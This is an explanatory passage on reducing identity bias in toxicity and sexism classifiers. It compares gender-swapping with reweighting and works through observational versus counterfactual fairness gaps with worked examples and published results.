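Görge and colleagues attribute the difference to how people use these words. English requires a pronoun even where gender is irrelevant, as in "The engineer said she would review the code", and such sentences are easy to swap. Writers seldom mention a person's age or religion unless it matters to the subject. The content assumption is therefore closer to the truth for gender than for most other identities, but the rater still rejected more than half of the plain method's decisions for gender.

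A language model that rewrites freely can also introduce errors. One of Tokpo and Calders's model-written copies is more grammatical than the plain swap, but it changes "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article", so the writer no longer says they were unable to read it.

None of these repairs handles statements that are sexist about one gender but not the other. "Men have no business commentating on football" is grammatical, fluent and free of factual errors, so it would pass a check for any of these qualities and still carry the wrong label. Karri and Mallireddy do check the label. If no keyword determines it, a classifier must confirm the original label with a confidence of at least 0.75, and people review about 5% of the accepted copies. They tried this only on the "cash" task, where gender can't affect the label.

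If a classifier trained on the same skewed data checked the swapped copies of the sexist tweets, it would tend to reject harmless copies about women, the kind of text the dataset lacks. People could label the copies instead, but then swapping would no longer save labelling work.

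## Whether identity and label should be independent

Swapping and reweighting both produce training data in which the group a text mentions doesn't predict its label. Zhang and colleagues justify this by treating real data as a distorted sample from an ideal world in which texts mentioning each group are abusive equally often. But moderators work with the comments people actually post, and people may well attack some groups more than others.

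A dataset can link "woman" with sexism for three reasons:

- **Skewed collection:** the collectors picked up too many sexist tweets about women, or too few harmless ones.
- **Biased annotation:** the labellers marked harmless tweets about women as sexist.
- **A real difference:** a larger share of tweets about women really is sexist.

Each method does something different in each case:

| Cause of the link | Reweighting | Gender-swapping |
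|---|---|---|
| Skewed collection | Undoes it, if selection depended only on label and identity | Balances the genders but keeps distorted links between the label and other words |
| Biased annotation | Keeps wrong labels but can outweigh them | Copies wrong labels to texts about the other gender |
| Real difference | Lowers scores for the more often attacked group | Does no harm if the rest of the text determines the label |

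The dataset alone can't show what caused a link between group and label. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, prove that skewed selection from a world with equal base rates could have produced any such link, so an engineer who assumes skewed selection will never find a contradiction in the data. Random mislabelling is easier to rule out. If labellers had missed a fixed share of the abuse against a group, regardless of its wording, no kind of text about that group would be labelled "abusive" almost every time.

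Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 3% of all tweets are abusive, whereas 24.7% of the tweets in Zhang's data are sexist. The way the tweets were collected must have greatly raised that share, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did so more for women than for men. To find out, someone would have to label a large random sample, because even 10,000 random tweets would contain at most about 300 abusive ones.

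### When selection depends on content

The sexist tweets almost certainly violate reweighting's assumption that selection depends only on label and identity. For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism" and "MKR" (the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets). They retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them.

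The search terms helped predict the label. Wiegand and colleagues found that "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. When they removed all 17 terms from the texts, a classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore selection by topic.

If the other assumptions hold, Bayes' theorem shows how much distortion remains after weighting:

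$$\frac{P_w(x,z,y)}{Q(x,z,y)}=\frac{Q(S=1\mid x,z,y)}{Q(S=1\mid z,y)}$$

The right-hand side compares a text's chance of selection with the average for its group-label cell. If sexist tweets about women that contained a search term were ten times as likely to enter the dataset as the average sexist tweet about women, they are still ten times too common after weighting.

Suppose that in the ideal distribution, 40 of the 200 tweets about women contain "commentator", and 35% of those 40 are sexist, the same rate as in the rest. The collectors keep 60 sexist and 40 harmless tweets about women, as before, but their search terms return nearly all the arguments about female commentators.

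| Sexist tweets about women | Ideal | Collected | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "commentator" | 14 of 40 (35%) | 14 of 16 (88%) | 8.2 of 11.4 (72%) |
| Without it | 56 of 160 (35%) | 46 of 84 (55%) | 26.8 of 88.6 (30%) |
| All | 70 of 200 (35%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

The weights correct the total, but "commentator" still looks like a strong sign of sexism, and the other tweets now look slightly too harmless. Gender-swapping leaves the figure for "commentator" at 88% if no tweet about a man contains the word.

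The weights still make gender independent of the label by arithmetic, however the tweets were selected, so the smaller gaps that Zhang's team measured on the templates don't depend on the assumption. But the proof that the weighted penalty equals the penalty in the ideal world fails.

An engineer who knows the topics could add them to $Z$, as Zhang's team did with text length. In the example, the 14 sexist "commentator" tweets would each get a weight of 0.4 and the two harmless ones a weight of 5.2, which would bring the sexist share to 35%. This makes sense only for words that shouldn't predict the label, which excludes "feminazi", an insult that a classifier should treat as evidence of sexism.

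Reweighting cannot make up for harmless tweets that the search could not have found. Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of tweets per author and collecting more random tweets that contain words like "commentator" and "football", most of which will be harmless. They concede that this dataset would still contain other biased words.

### Labels that were wrong from the start

Some of the link between women and sexism may come from the labelling. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves and asked a student of gender studies to review their work. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and 98% of the reviewer's changes were to "neither sexist nor racist". Many of these tweets lacked context, and the two researchers preferred to label many of them "sexist", including a complaint about the lemon tarts on *My Kitchen Rules*.

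If the reviewer was right about such tweets, neither method corrects their labels. Swapping makes a second text with the same wrong label, and reweighting changes only how much the mislabeled tweet counts in training.

Changing how much each comment counts can be enough to offset wrong labels. Suppose that 100 of the 200 comments about some group are plainly abusive, but labellers mark 60 of them as harmless. A classifier trained on these labels makes the fewest errors against them by passing all 100. If 35% of the whole dataset is labelled abusive, the 40 correctly labelled comments each get a weight of 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, and the 60 mislabelled ones each get 0.65/0.80 = 0.81. The correct labels now outweigh the wrong ones by 70 to 49, so the classifier minimises its weighted error by flagging all 100.

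Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that with unlimited data, reweighting recovers the best classifier if labellers mislabel positive cases from one group at random, or if collectors drop them at random. The proof assumes that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best classifier makes equally many errors in each group, spread evenly over all kinds of cases.

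Reweighting can fail when a dataset has both selection bias and labelling bias. In an example adapted from the research literature, 100 of 400 comments about a group are abusive, the same share as for everyone else. Collectors discard 200 of the 300 harmless comments, and labellers mark half of the abusive ones as harmless. The dataset now has 200 comments about the group, 50 of them labelled abusive. That 25% matches the true rate, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. Half of the abuse still has the wrong label, and a classifier does equally well on the training data whether it flags all the abuse or none of it.

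*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) derives different weights for biased labels and proves that these weights lead to an unbiased classifier. It assumes that the labellers, though biased, otherwise tried to be accurate.

The alternative is to change the labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried this on tweets in African American English, which labellers too often mark as toxic. They used the language model GPT-3 to translate the tweets labelled toxic into English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets this way. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

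A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8% with the original labels. The best automatic debiasing method tested had a rate of 13.7%, but the tests did not include swapping or reweighting. These error rates are approximate because the test tweets kept their original labels, which may be biased. On separate tweets by users who had stated their race, the classifier had flagged tweets by Black users 5.4 percentage points more often than tweets by white users. Relabelling reduced this difference to 3.7 points.

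### When a group really is attacked more often

If the labels and the data collection are sound and the base rates really differ, the weights move the classifier's predictions away from the true outcomes. Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect in simulations, so they knew that every recorded outcome was correct. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population, and its members were less likely, equally likely or more likely than group B's to have the predicted outcome. For each of these six conditions, they simulated 10,000 people 3,000 times and trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights.

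Reweighting hurt a group most when it was the minority and had the higher base rate, 13.5% against 10%. With logistic regression, that group's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the two groups' false negative rates shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but 74% of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2 percentage points, because the weights pull both groups toward the overall base rate, which is always closer to that of the larger group.

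The weights raised the minority's false negative rate with all six classifiers, by between 3.9 and 6.2 points. With the decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates were almost equal before weighting and differed by 4.3 points afterwards. Overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

The data were numbers rather than text, and group membership was unrelated to the other features, which is rarely true of language. Suppose the same pattern held in moderation, and 1,350 of 10,000 comments mentioning a small religious minority were abusive. Without weights, the classifier would miss about 414 of the abusive comments. With weights, it would miss about 82 more and flag about 154 fewer comments about the group overall, so more than half of the flags removed would have been correct. Members of a frequently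 attacked group would see more abuse, though fewer comments about them would be wrongly flagged.

The difference in base rates can be much larger in text than in the simulation, where the weights multiplied the minority's odds by about 0.77. For Wikipedia comments containing "gay", the weights would divide the odds of toxicity by 12.7, if "gay" is the only identity term considered. A comment with a 90% chance of being toxic would then score 0.41 and pass at a threshold of 0.5. Plain abuse would still be caught, since a comment with a 99.9% chance would score 0.99, but more ambiguous toxic comments could be missed.

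Swapping carries less risk here if a text's label doesn't depend on the gender it mentions, as the method assumes. Favier and colleagues call this condition "We're All Equal" and distinguish it from equal base rates. Suppose that insults are as abusive toward women as toward men, but women receive more of them. A classifier trained on swapped data can still flag more comments about women, because more of those comments contain insults. Reweighting would lower the scores of borderline comments about women.

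Ionescu and colleagues point out that a recorded base rate may be wrong. For example, doctors diagnose postpartum depression less often in mothers from ethnic minorities because they screen them less. A minority with a high true rate can then have a low recorded rate, and the weights raise its predicted risk, which may correct the error. The same could happen in moderation if labellers overlooked abuse of a particular group. For the sexist tweets, the recorded rate for women is probably too high, because the search terms favoured sexist tweets about women. Lowering the scores of tweets about women is then at least partly a correction. How far to lower them depends on the true base rates, which nobody has measured.

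### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Real differences in base rates also force a choice between definitions of fairness. Let $p_z$ be the base rate of group $z$, and suppose that a classifier has the same error rates for every group. The share of a group's texts that it flags is

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid z)=p_z(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p_z)\,\text{FPR}$$

For two groups, these shares differ by $(p_1-p_2)(1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR})$. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is no better than guessing.

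Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are abusive, depends on the base rate too. In the form of odds,

$$\frac{\text{precision}_z}{1-\text{precision}_z}=\frac{p_z}{1-p_z}\cdot\frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this relation to Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017. In the table, a classifier misses 20% of the abusive comments and flags 10% of the harmless ones in each group of 1,000 comments.

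| Abusive comments | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 45% | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 24% | 67% |

To raise the second group's precision to 89% while still catching 160 abusive comments, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than 20 harmless ones, which would lower its false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%. To flag 45% of the second group's comments, it would have to flag at least 250, or 31%, of the harmless ones.

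*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that equal error rates and equal precision conflict unless base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. A perfect classifier would still flag half of the first group's comments and a fifth of the second's, so only equal base rates reconcile all three criteria. If $p_z$ is the same for every group, both formulas give every group the same value, which explains the agreement that Zhang and colleagues proved.

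Template sentences are built to have equal base rates, so a classifier can satisfy all three criteria on them and still violate at least one on real comments. Skewed test data can also make a perfect classifier look unfair. In an example from Blum and Stangl, half of each group's cases are positive, but half of one group's positive cases are missing from the data. A perfect classifier then flags a third of that group and half of the other, so an engineer who insisted on equal flagging rates in these data would reject it.

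The most important criterion depends on what happens to a flagged comment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty. By analogy, a site whose moderators read every flagged comment might care most about missing abuse at the same rate for every group, and a site that deletes flagged comments automatically might care more about equal false positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) disputes that equal false positive rates measure fairness at all. When base rates differ, equal false positive rates are incompatible with calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of abuse whichever group a comment mentions.

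## Whether fairness is judged on real sentences or altered ones

A site that has settled on equal false positive rates still has to choose which sentences to measure them on. It can compare real comments about women with real comments about men, or swap the gender words in each comment and check whether the classifier's output changes. Each method tends to do better on the test that resembles it, swapping on altered comments and reweighting on real ones, so the choice affects any comparison of the two.

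### Two ways to define the gap

The observational false positive gap is the difference between two error rates on real texts. With $f$ for texts about women and $m$ for texts about men, it is

$$G_{\text{obs}}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,Z=f)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,Z=m)$$

For the counterfactual gap, let $\hat y(x^-,z)$ be 1 if the classifier flags the text $x^-$ when its gender words are those of $z$, and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is the average effect of changing those words in harmless texts:

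$$G_{\text{cf}}=E\big[\hat y(X^-,f)-\hat y(X^-,m)\mid Y=0\big]$$

A positive value means more false positives for women. The false negative gaps have the same form, but with missed abusive texts in place of flagged harmless ones.

Chen and colleagues, who call the two kinds of gap statistical and causal, average the difference between the two scores with its sign. Garg and colleagues average the absolute difference. If changing "he" to "she" raises the score of half the texts by 0.2 and lowers the score of the other half by 0.2, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.2.

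Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, fit 22 published bias measures into one scheme. Sixteen of them, including FPED and FNED, compare groups of texts, and the other six, the counterfactual measures, compare versions of the same text. Most of the group measures use the classifier's decisions, while all six counterfactual measures use its scores, so they detect changes too small to alter a decision. Czarnowska and her co-authors conclude that the right measure depends on the question being asked.

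Supporters of counterfactual measures argue that when a classifier makes more errors on real comments about one gender, it is hard to tell why. Comments about women may differ from comments about men in topic, length or tone, and any of these could explain a higher error rate. If only the gender words change, they must be the cause of any difference in the classifier's output. Garg and colleagues add that Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equalized odds, showed that observational criteria can't always distinguish reasonable uses of identity from unreasonable ones.

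Altered sentences may be nonsensical or no longer fit their labels, and other words can still reveal the original gender after a swap. Observational measures avoid these problems by using real sentences, and they count the errors that people on a site actually experience, whatever their cause.

### How a classifier can pass one test and fail the other

The observational gap is the sum of two parts:

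$$\begin{aligned}G_{\text{obs}}={}&\sum_{x^-}P(x^-\mid Y=0,f)\,\big[\hat y(x^-,f)-\hat y(x^-,m)\big]\\&+\sum_{x^-}\big[P(x^-\mid Y=0,f)-P(x^-\mid Y=0,m)\big]\,\hat y(x^-,m)\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the effect of the gender words, averaged over the harmless comments about women. The bottom line is the effect of every other difference between comments about women and comments about men. If a classifier doesn't use gender words, the top line is zero, but the bottom line may still be large.

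Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments that mention football and 5% of other harmless comments, regardless of the gender mentioned. Football comes up in 40% of the harmless comments about women and 10% of those about men, and the two groups are the same size. The table compares this classifier with two alternatives.

| Classifier | Flagged, women | Flagged, men | Observational gap | Counterfactual gap |
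|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender words | 15% | 7.5% | +7.5 points | 0 |
| Flags half as often if the gender words are female | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0 | −5.6 points |
| Ignores gender words and football | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier in the middle row achieves equal error rates by treating identical comments differently. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict in general terms. If a finished model flags two groups at different rates, an engineer who can change only its outputs has to adjust them differently for each group to close the gap. Retraining can avoid the conflict, as the last row shows, because the classifier can stop relying on the other words that cause the gap.

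In the extreme case Garg and colleagues describe, two identity terms never occur in the same contexts. A classifier can then label every real text correctly and every altered one incorrectly, which satisfies equalized odds but fails the counterfactual test completely.

Chen's team demonstrated the difference with a model simple enough to adjust by hand. The model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had, using nearly 400,000 online biographies with the job titles deleted. It was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and adds up a learned weight for each word. The team multiplied the weights of the gender words by a factor. Larger factors increased both kinds of gap, and negative factors reversed their direction. At a factor of zero, the model ignored the gender words, which eliminated the counterfactual gap for every occupation but left an observational gap for most of them.

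The two measures sometimes differed on which gender the model favoured. It recognized real female pastors 1.3 percentage points more often than real male ones. But it recognized pastors 8.8 points less often when the same biographies had female gender words instead of male ones. The rest of the text in the women's biographies offset the effect of the female words.

Removing the gender words before training does not eliminate the bias. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on biographies without pronouns and other overt signs of gender still recognized women's and men's occupations at rates that differed by 11.2 points.

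### Biographies: reweighting narrows both gaps

Chen's team then trained larger language models on the biographies using swapping, Kamiran and Calders's weights, or both. The table gives the results for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The gaps are in the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the model correctly assigns to it. Each figure is a root mean square over the 28 occupations, which ignores the direction of the gaps and counts large ones more heavily.

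| Training | Accuracy | Observational gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 95.49% | 7.85 ± 0.76 | 2.57 ± 0.51 |
| swapped | 95.47% | 7.27 ± 0.87 | 0.21 ± 0.04 |
| reweighted | 95.26% | 4.27 ± 0.43 | 0.39 ± 0.09 |
| swapped and reweighted | 95.43% | 4.30 ± 0.42 | 0.14 ± 0.02 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe the scale as logarithmic, but they report gaps for single occupations as ordinary fractions of around 0.1, so these values must be in hundredths. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

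Swapping removed 92% of the counterfactual gap but only 7% of the observational gap, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Reweighting removed 85% of the counterfactual gap and 46% of the observational gap, and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. It therefore did nearly as well as swapping on the test that itself uses swapped text, and far better on real biographies. Results with BERT were similar, with the observational gap falling from 7.47 to 6.49 after swapping and to 4.63 after reweighting.

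The word list probably explains part of swapping's weak result on real biographies. It covers pronouns and titles such as "Mr" but not the first names in the biographies, so a model trained on the swapped copies could still link "Mary" with nursing. The counterfactual test uses the same list, so it can't detect that link.

### Comments: each method widens the other gap

For toxicity, Chen's team used 42,523 training comments from news sites that annotators had clearly marked as about women or about men. They report the share of each class that BERT classified correctly. The table converts these shares into error rates, which reverses the sign of each gap. Gaps are women minus men, in percentage points, with standard deviations over five runs.

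| Training | False positives, observational | False positives, counterfactual | False negatives, observational | False negatives, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | −1.28 ± 0.30 | +0.73 ± 0.11 | +2.77 ± 0.67 | −2.33 ± 1.06 |
| swapped | −1.52 ± 0.29 | +0.24 ± 0.06 | +2.62 ± 2.07 | −0.36 ± 0.57 |
| reweighted | −0.39 ± 0.26 | +1.05 ± 0.25 | −2.09 ± 0.85 | −4.92 ± 0.53 |
| swapped and reweighted | −0.62 ± 0.40 | +0.24 ± 0.10 | −0.56 ± 1.27 | −1.08 ± 0.74 |

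Before any treatment, the two measures gave opposite results. BERT wrongly flagged real harmless comments about women less often than those about men, but changing a comment's gender words from male to female made BERT more likely to flag it. The female words raised the score, while the other words in comments about women lowered it by more.

Swapping removed most of the effect of the gender words. The observational false positive gap then grew slightly, from 1.28 to 1.52 points, as one would expect when one of two opposing effects disappears. The increase is smaller than the standard deviation.

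Reweighting did nearly the reverse, probably because of the training data. In this dataset, unlike in the sexist tweets, comments about men are more often toxic (12.1%) than comments about women (10.0%). To make the rates equal, the weights raise the odds of toxicity for comments about women by about 23% relative to comments about men. BERT already treated female words as a sign of toxicity, so the weights strengthened a bias that swapping would have removed. The stronger bias offset the effect of the other words and cut the observational false positive gap by 70%, but it also roughly doubled the counterfactual false negative gap.

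On real comments, reweighting overcorrected the gap in false negatives. BERT had missed toxic comments about women 2.8 points more often than those about men, and after reweighting it missed them 2.1 points less often. In the biographies, weakening the link between gender and occupation narrowed both gaps, probably because gender words and other words pushed the predictions in the same direction for most occupations.

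The standard deviations measure only variation between training runs, so they understate the uncertainty in the observational false negative gaps. If the 5,448 test comments have the same proportions as the training data, roughly 320 toxic comments are about women and 270 are about men. A gap of 2.8 points is then equivalent to nine comments about women. If BERT misses a third of the toxic comments, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points. The counterfactual gaps are more reliable because they come from comparing each comment with its own altered version.

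The pattern for ALBERT was similar. Reweighting cut the observational false positive gap from 1.21 to 0.39 points but increased the counterfactual false negative gap from 1.90 to 4.13. Neither method noticeably reduced AUC for either model.

Since fewer comments about women are toxic, a perfect classifier would flag them about 2.1 points less often, so equal flagging rates would have been the wrong target for these comments. The untreated BERT flagged comments about women 2.8 points less often, the swapped version 3.0 and the reweighted version 1.4. Reweighting therefore moved the difference from above the correct value to below it.

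### Combining the two methods

Reweighting has no effect if the weights are computed from the dataset enlarged by gender-swapping, because each gender already has the same share of every label and so every weight is 1. Chen and colleagues instead computed the weights from the original data.

In the biographies dataset, each copy had the same weight as its original. Female surgeons are rare in the data, so their biographies get more weight, as do the male copies of those biographies. The copies break the link between pronouns and occupation, while the weights weaken the link between occupation and the other words typical of women's biographies. This explains why combining the methods kept nearly all of reweighting's improvement on real biographies and produced a smaller counterfactual gap than either method alone.

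The same design worked poorly on the comments. The difference in flagging rates between real comments about women and men fell only from 2.8 to 2.3 points. Chen's team suspects that comments mentioning both genders are the cause, since swapping can reverse which gender dominates. They tried giving each copy the weight for its new gender, which reduced the difference to 1.8 points but left a counterfactual difference of 0.65. Giving every copy a weight of 1 kept the first difference at 1.8 and lowered the counterfactual difference to 0.33, and they adopted that version.

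This combination makes all four gaps in the table smaller than they are without treatment. But reweighting alone left a smaller observational gap in false positives, and swapping alone left a smaller counterfactual gap in false negatives. Since the team chose the combination based on the same figures it reports as its main results, it apparently made the choice on the test comments. The combination may therefore do somewhat worse on new comments.

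They also combined swapping with resampling, which drops or repeats examples instead of weighting them. They resampled the biographies before swapping, but swapped the comments first and then balanced the originals and the copies separately. On the comments, dropping examples and swapping gave the smallest counterfactual false positive gap, 0.11 points, with an observational gap of 0.57 points. On the biographies, the same combination lowered ALBERT's accuracy by almost 0.8 points.

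### Fifty identity terms and a student replication

Garg and colleagues had earlier measured both kinds of gap for many identities at once. They trained convolutional networks on the Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms in training and keeping 15 others for testing. For one network, they replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, a method they call blindness. They added copies of comments with different identity terms to another network's training data, and penalized a third for scoring a comment and its altered version differently.

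The counterfactual gaps below are average absolute differences in score on short harmless comments. The observational gaps are average differences in error rate between pairs of identity terms.

| Training | Counterfactual gap | False positives, observational | False negatives, observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | .140 | .084 | .082 |
| placeholder | .000 | .039 | .114 |
| altered copies | .127 | .065 | .083 |
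| strongest penalty | .002 | .041 | .112 |

The placeholder network could not distinguish between training terms, yet its false negative rates still differed by 11 points on average, more than before. Its false positive rates became more equal. The placeholder also made some scores equal but wrong. The untreated network gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. With the placeholder, both scored 0.61, above the threshold of 0.5, so the second sentence was now wrongly classified as toxic too.

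None of the methods helped much with terms outside the training list. The counterfactual gap for those terms was .091 without treatment, .090 with the placeholder, .087 with altered copies and .076 with the strongest penalty.

Adding altered copies helped little here, even on the counterfactual test, and on harmless template sentences the gap rose from .180 to .226. *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, by Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, students at Carleton College, suggests an explanation. The students added a copy for every possible replacement term, up to 34 per comment, and the gap on harmless real comments fell from .064 to .024, a 63% reduction compared with 9% in the original. When they added only one random copy per comment, the gap fell to .056, a 13% reduction. The original paper does not specify how many copies it used, and the students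 suspect it used only some of the possible ones.

The strongest penalty did worse in the replication. It brought the counterfactual gap close to zero, but mainly because the network labeled most comments harmless. A classifier can get a small counterfactual gap, or low FPED and FNED, just by doing this. The original test comments were private and the students used a different set, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

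More recent results for race show how much the two measures can differ. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on news-site comments that mention Black or white people. Swapping cut the average change in score between versions of a comment from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But on real comments, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap between their false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5.

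This does not hold in every case. For comments about three religions, swapping reduced all three measures, with the false negative measure falling from 30.9 to 24.1. For gender, swapping narrowed the false negative gap but widened the false positive gap. Balancing groups and labels together, which is similar to reweighting, also had mixed effects. For race, it increased the change in score to 4.4 points and narrowed neither observational gap.

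Swapping can also narrow observational gaps considerably, as it did on Tokpo's balanced test comments. The training data in that case linked women strongly with toxicity, and the gender words presumably caused most of the gap. Swapping has little effect on a gap caused by other words.

### Why template tests favour swapping

The frames of a template test set give texts about women and texts about men exactly the same other words:

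$$P(x^-\mid Y,f)=P(x^-\mid Y,m)\quad\text{and so}\quad G_{\text{obs}}=G_{\text{cf}}$$

With two genders, the FPED on templates is the absolute value of the counterfactual gap. Czarnowska and colleagues class FPED as a group measure, which it is on real comments, but on templates it measures only the effect of the identity terms. This is why swapping had an advantage in the template tests on the sexist tweets. Reweighting can also reduce errors caused by other words, but a template test doesn't measure that improvement.

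The same applies to test sets made by swapping words in real comments. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, built one with 55,476 comments, so that each race, religion and gender appeared in the same contexts. Changing only the test set changed how biased a classifier looked. For RoBERTa without debiasing, the difference in the share of toxic comments caught between marginalized and other religious groups rose from 3 points on the original test comments to 16 on the swapped ones, while the difference between genders fell from 8.4 points to 3.1.

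Elsafoury and colleagues then used the swapped test set to compare ways of treating the training data. Swapping reduced RoBERTa's religious gap from 16 points to 0.3. Generating extra toxic comments until about half of each group's comments were toxic reduced it only to 7.1. They also measured how much the score changed on average between versions of the same comment. For BERT and gender, the average change was 0.001 without treatment, 0.0007 with swapping and 0.025 with the extra toxic comments.

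They concluded that swapping was the most effective treatment, but they had made the training and test data with the same procedure. Generating toxic comments also differs from reweighting, because it greatly raises the share of toxic text and leads the classifier to flag more. Even on a test that favoured it, swapping didn't always help. With RoBERTa, the racial gap in the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 1.1 to 3.8 points.

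### Which measure suits which use

To learn whose harmless comments it removes or whose abuse it overlooks, a site needs to measure the gaps in error rates between groups on its own recent comments. This requires enough comments for each group and labels the site trusts. When a term is too rare for that, altered sentences may be the only practical test.

Counterfactual gaps are better for finding a cause. If a classifier has a large observational gap but almost no counterfactual one, swapping the same words more is unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to look for other words that lead to errors, such as names or topics. If both gaps are large and have the same sign, the identity terms are a good place to start.

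A counterfactual test also depends less on what people happen to be discussing. In the football example, the classifier that flags comments half as often when the gender words are female has equal error rates only while football remains a common topic in comments about women. If football's share of those comments fell from 40% to 10%, the same as in comments about men, the classifier would wrongly flag 3.75% of harmless comments about women and 7.5% of those about men. The classifier that ignores gender words would then have no gap of either kind.

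A counterfactual test would also penalize a classifier for correctly giving "She should smile more" and "He should smile more" different labels. Before using such a test on a sexism classifier, someone has to check which sentences keep their label when the gender changes.

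## Rare examples, extreme weights and large models

Some groups are the target of only a handful of the abusive texts in a dataset. Reweighting can only use those few texts and gives each a large weight, whereas gender-swapping creates more examples by swapping the gender in texts about the other gender.

### A few texts with large weights

In the corpus of 200 tweets, each of the 10 sexist tweets about men has a weight of 3.5. The effective sample size shows how much reliability such unequal weights cost:

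$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If every text's penalty has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average penalty has variance $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, or $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, so the weighted corpus is about as informative as $n_{\text{eff}}$ texts with equal weights. The 200 weights sum to 200 and their squares sum to 295.5, so the effective size is 40,000/295.5, or about 135. For the 100 tweets about men, it is 10,000/169.4, or about 59.

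The loss grows quickly as the number of examples in the cell falls. In the table, the number of tweets about men stays at 100 and only the number of sexist ones changes.

| Sexist tweets about men | Weight of each | Effective size, men | Effective size, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 59 | 135 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 39 | 102 |
| 1 | 30.5 | 10 | 36 |

In the last row, a single tweet carries 30.5% of the total weight for men, so a classifier could learn to treat that tweet's particular words as signs of sexism against men. Even the figure of 59 in the first row gives too favorable a picture, because most of it comes from harmless tweets rather than the 10 sexist ones.

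Engineers can limit the weights, as Surana did, but this brings back some of the bias. A limit of 10 raises the effective size for men in the last row from 10 to 42, but sexist tweets then make up only 13% of the weight for men instead of the intended 30.5%.

Reweighting cannot make up for a combination of group and label that has no examples, which can happen by chance. If 1% of tweets about men are sexist, a random sample of 100 tweets about men contains no sexist ones about 37% of the time. Gender-swapping would still supply examples by adding 60 altered copies of the sexist tweets about women.

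### How many examples accurate copies save

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* that training on accurate altered copies takes fewer original examples than reweighting. They study texts in which an attribute, such as a doctor's writing style in a medical note, predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. They assume that, among texts with the same label, the attribute is independent of everything in the text that bears on the label. Changing the attribute in a copy therefore leaves its label unchanged, which gender-swapping also assumes.

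Let $R_Q(h)$ be the error of a classifier $h$ on the ideal distribution, $\hat R_w(h)$ its weighted error on $N$ training texts, and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the bound fails. For reweighting, they apply a 2010 theorem by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri:

$$R_Q(h)\le \hat R_w(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{d_\infty\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Here $d_\infty$ is the largest weight and $d_2$ is the average squared weight, which equals $N/n_{\text{eff}}$. The square root is thus the usual margin of error with the effective sample size in place of the real one. (Feder and colleagues print $d_2$ with the observed proportions on top of the fraction and the ideal ones below. This looks like a slip, because that version hardly grows as a cell empties.)

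For copies, with $K$ groups and $\hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)$ as the error on the originals and copies together, the bound is

$$R_Q(h)\le \hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac1K\sum_z D_z+\lambda$$

$D_z$ is the distance between the texts produced for group $z$ and the texts people would really write about that group. The last term, $\lambda$, is the extra error if the best classifier for the copies is not the best one for real texts. $N$ counts only the originals. Feder and colleagues stress that the copies encode knowledge of how the attribute changes a text and are not extra data in the usual sense.

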